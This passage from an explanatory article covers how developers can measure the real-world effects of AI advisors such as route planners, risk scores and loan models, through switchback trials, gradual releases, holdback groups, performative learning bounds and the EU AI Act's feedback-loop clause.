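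Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to work out what such a test would have found. Alternating daily between the mostly limited and mostly unlimited connections gave results close to those of the full comparison. Switching only once, between Thursday and Friday, gave a biased result for download speed, probably because people watch differently at weekends. The same problem affects any simple comparison of results before and after a release.

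The main difficulty is *carry-over*, where one period's version affects the next period's results. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off between switching frequently, which balances the two versions over time, and using longer periods, which let earlier effects fade. Spang and colleagues suggest starting with one-day periods for network software.

Longer periods leave fewer independent comparisons, however many trips or sessions the developer records. If a trial lasts 24 days and each version has to run for four days at a time, there are six periods and only 20 ways to choose three of them for the new version. Even if the new version had no effect, the most favourable arrangement would come up one time in 20. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds that analysts who discard the start of each period to avoid carry-over lose still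 more data.

Some effects don't fade. If drivers learn the shortcut from the app, they can keep using it on days when the app hides it. All 4,000 drivers might then take 80 minutes under both versions, and the switchback test would show no harm. Comparing separate areas is safer for advice that people remember.

### Learning from a gradual release

Companies usually release a new version to a small share of users and then increase the share. This limits the damage from a bad version and can reveal interference if the developer records both groups' results at every stage.

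In the bridge example, when 200 people have the app, trips take 42 minutes for users and 66 for other drivers. With 400 users, they take 44 and 67 minutes. The app still appears to save 23 minutes, but trips now take longer for both groups. If users' trips keep getting one minute longer for every 100 new users, they will take 80 minutes once all 4,000 drivers have the app, compared with 65 minutes before the release.

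This prediction is exact only because travel times in the example rise in a straight line. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) finds that combining data from several stages reduces the bias from interference, but that a large bias can remain if the release has reached only a limited share of users. Other changes during the release, such as a school holiday, can also distort the result.

Before any of these trials, the developer should decide how much harm would be unacceptable. The release should stop if trips or health outcomes are worse by more than that limit, or if the result is too uncertain to rule this out. For example, if the limit is one extra minute per trip and the trial finds a saving of half a minute, give or take three minutes, the advice could still be making trips up to 2.5 minutes longer.

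### Keeping a group without the advice

Borrowers may take years to adapt to a new loan model, so even a good trial can end before they do. A developer can continue the comparison after the trial by keeping a *holdback group* that doesn't get the advice.

When people affect each other, the holdback group should consist of whole areas or clinics. The Netflix connection where 95% of sessions had the limit was much like a release with a small holdback group, and comparing sessions with and without the limit on that connection gave the wrong answer.

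A lender with a small holdback group can detect only large effects. If 10% of borrowers default when the lender doesn't use the model, a holdback group of 1,000 lets the lender estimate that rate to within about 1.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is enough to notice that the model has raised defaults to 13%, but not to 11%. A group of 10,000 would narrow the margin to about 0.6 points. Both margins assume that borrowers default independently of one another, so a holdback made up of whole bank branches would have to be larger to give the same precision.

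In medicine, it would be hard to justify withholding an AI's advice from a comparison group once a trial has clearly shown that the advice saves lives. The comparison also weakens over time, as doctors change jobs and drivers tell each other about shortcuts.

### What to monitor after release

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment, including in subgroups chosen in advance. The same idea applies to other advisors. The measures in the right-hand column below would have revealed harms described earlier.

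| Advisor | Usual measure | Also track |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Error in predicted travel times | Travel times of all drivers, including those without the app, and traffic on residential streets |
| Medical risk score | AUC and calibration | Survival, side effects and who gets treatment |
| Loan model | Error in predicted defaults | Number of defaults, interest paid and refusals of reliable borrowers |
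| Chatbot | Users' ratings | Whether the advice worked weeks later, and whether users regret it or have come to believe something false |

Falling accuracy can be a sign of success, as when doctors prevent the heart attacks that a model predicts. A holdback group helps to tell success from failure. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of certain patients will return to hospital within a month. Nurses call these patients after they go home, and only 18% return. If 30% of similar patients at clinics without the model return, the prediction was right for patients who get no calls, and the programme prevents 12 returns per 100 patients. If only 18% of those patients return too, the model is out of date and the calls probably make no difference.

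The same comparison helps to separate the model's influence from outside changes. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. A triage system, by contrast, may change which patients arrive. If a change appears only in clinics that use the model, the model probably caused it.

If people who receive the advice fare worse than the holdback group by more than the limit set before the trial, the developer should withdraw the advisor. A fall in accuracy alone is a reason to investigate.

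To make these comparisons possible, the developer should save a dated copy of the data from before the release and keep collecting data from the holdback group. For everyone else, the records should include the model version, the prediction, the action that followed and the outcome. Wisconsin's dropout programme lacked records of the help students received. Data from a holdback group are free of the model's influence only if other people's use of the model leaves the group largely unaffected, which isn't the case for drivers without a navigation app who sit in traffic caused by its users.

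### Changing the world and learning from it

A model that helps many people also changes the data its developer learns from. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a developer who trains a model on a sample and then releases it more widely. For example, a company might test a navigation model in San Francisco and want to know how well it will predict traffic in the whole Bay Area.

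They proved an upper limit on how much larger the error could be in the wider population than in the sample. Part of this limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on

m/n,

where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in response to the predictions in any one round. If the same share of people react, a larger sample doesn't reduce this part. Retraining repeatedly on the same people can make it grow, and it grows exponentially if their reactions are strong enough.

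The limit has to allow for the worst case, in which people in the sample make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them false. In the navigation example, drivers in San Francisco would do what the app predicts, and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area would do the opposite. The model would then look excellent in the test but fail when used in the rest of the Bay Area.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the result with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. They imagined a job centre that uses a model to predict who will stay unemployed and offers those people training. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 people, about 3%, had changed. If these changes were reactions to the model, its loss among all job seekers could exceed its loss in the sample by up to 0.30, with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and people's reactions for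 the other 0.29. This is a wide margin, because a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of only 0.69.

In a simulation with similar data, the guarantee became weaker as the job centre trained more people. This is the trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because the more people a model affects, the less its developer can guarantee about its accuracy elsewhere. But a weaker guarantee doesn't mean the predictions get worse, and it is no reason to train fewer job seekers if the training works.

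Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the initial model, trained before anyone reacted to its predictions, to predict outside the sample when the strongest guarantee is needed. The later data are still useful for estimating how many people will react. This advice assumes that the developer doesn't know how people react and that nothing else changes.

### Measuring uncertainty after retraining

Influence also makes it harder to say how precise a retrained model is. A chance error in one model changes the data, and the next model learns from those data. If the model has one parameter, the variance of its error follows the rule

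next variance = s² + g² × current variance,

where s² is the variance from sampling in the current round and g is how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. If g is between −1 and 1, the variance settles at s²/(1 − g²).

With g = 0.4, the standard error is 9% larger than the one calculated from the current sample alone. With g = 0.9, it is 2.3 times the calculated one, and a developer who ignored this would report "95%" confidence intervals that contain the true value only about 61% of the time.

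*Statistical Inference under Performativity* gives a method for computing confidence intervals that include this inherited error. The method estimates how sensitive the data are to the model, for instance by slightly varying the model in use. In a simulated loan market with strong feedback and 10,000 new cases per round, 95% intervals that ignored the inherited error contained the right value for the current model 89% of the time. Including the error raised this to almost 95%.

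A developer who trained only once and treated the result as the stable point would do far worse. Intervals built from that first model contained the stable point in 4.43% of runs, because the model was still far from it. With weak feedback, they contained it in 82% of runs.

The method relies on conditions like those of the convergence theorem, and the researchers tested it only in simulations, some of which used real data. It also measures only how precisely the developer knows the stable point. A hospital could locate the stable point of its radiotherapy model precisely even while use of the model was causing deaths.

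### Loosening a rule step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose a way to keep a chosen loss below a limit while people react. The developer starts with the safest possible rule, such as lending to nobody, and loosens it in steps. Each new rule has to satisfy

loss on current data + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ limit.

The number τ allows for people's reactions and has to be larger than their true sensitivity to the rule.

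Suppose that a bank lends to applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 10%. It counts its loss as the share of all applicants who get a loan and default, and wants to keep this below 5%. On current data, raising the cutoff to 14% would give a loss of 1.8%. With a sampling margin of 1% and τ = 0.5, the total is

1.8% + 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 4.8%,

so the bank may take this step. It may not go straight to 15%. If the loss there would be 2%, the total would be 2% + 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 5.5%, which is too high. After moving to 14%, the bank collects new data and repeats the calculation from there.

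Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the developer chooses in advance, every rule along the way stays within the limit. They demonstrate the method in experiments on predicting credit default.

The developer rarely knows people's sensitivity and has to choose τ by judgement. A value that is too low removes the guarantee, and a high one slows the process. The method also requires data on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank's records can't show. The limit protects only against the loss that the developer chose, so in this example refusing everyone counts as perfectly safe, although it harms people who need a loan and would repay it.

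### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Providers must design these systems to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops that remain.

This duty does not apply yet. Providers were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, says the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

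National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, education and employment among the areas with stand-alone high-risk systems. Loan models and some AI systems used in schools would therefore have to comply from December 2027. High-risk AI built into medical devices would have a later deadline.

The feedback clause leaves out many of the advisors discussed here. A navigation app or general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. A medical score that never changes after release doesn't continue to learn, so the clause doesn't cover it even if doctors' reactions make its predictions come true. It is less clear whether a model continues to learn if its developer retrains it once a year and releases each version separately.

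The feedback clause is also about biased outputs, so it may not cover a self-fulfilling prediction that is accurate. It doesn't require a trial, a holdback group or any measurement of how people fare, though other articles require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and monitor their systems after release.
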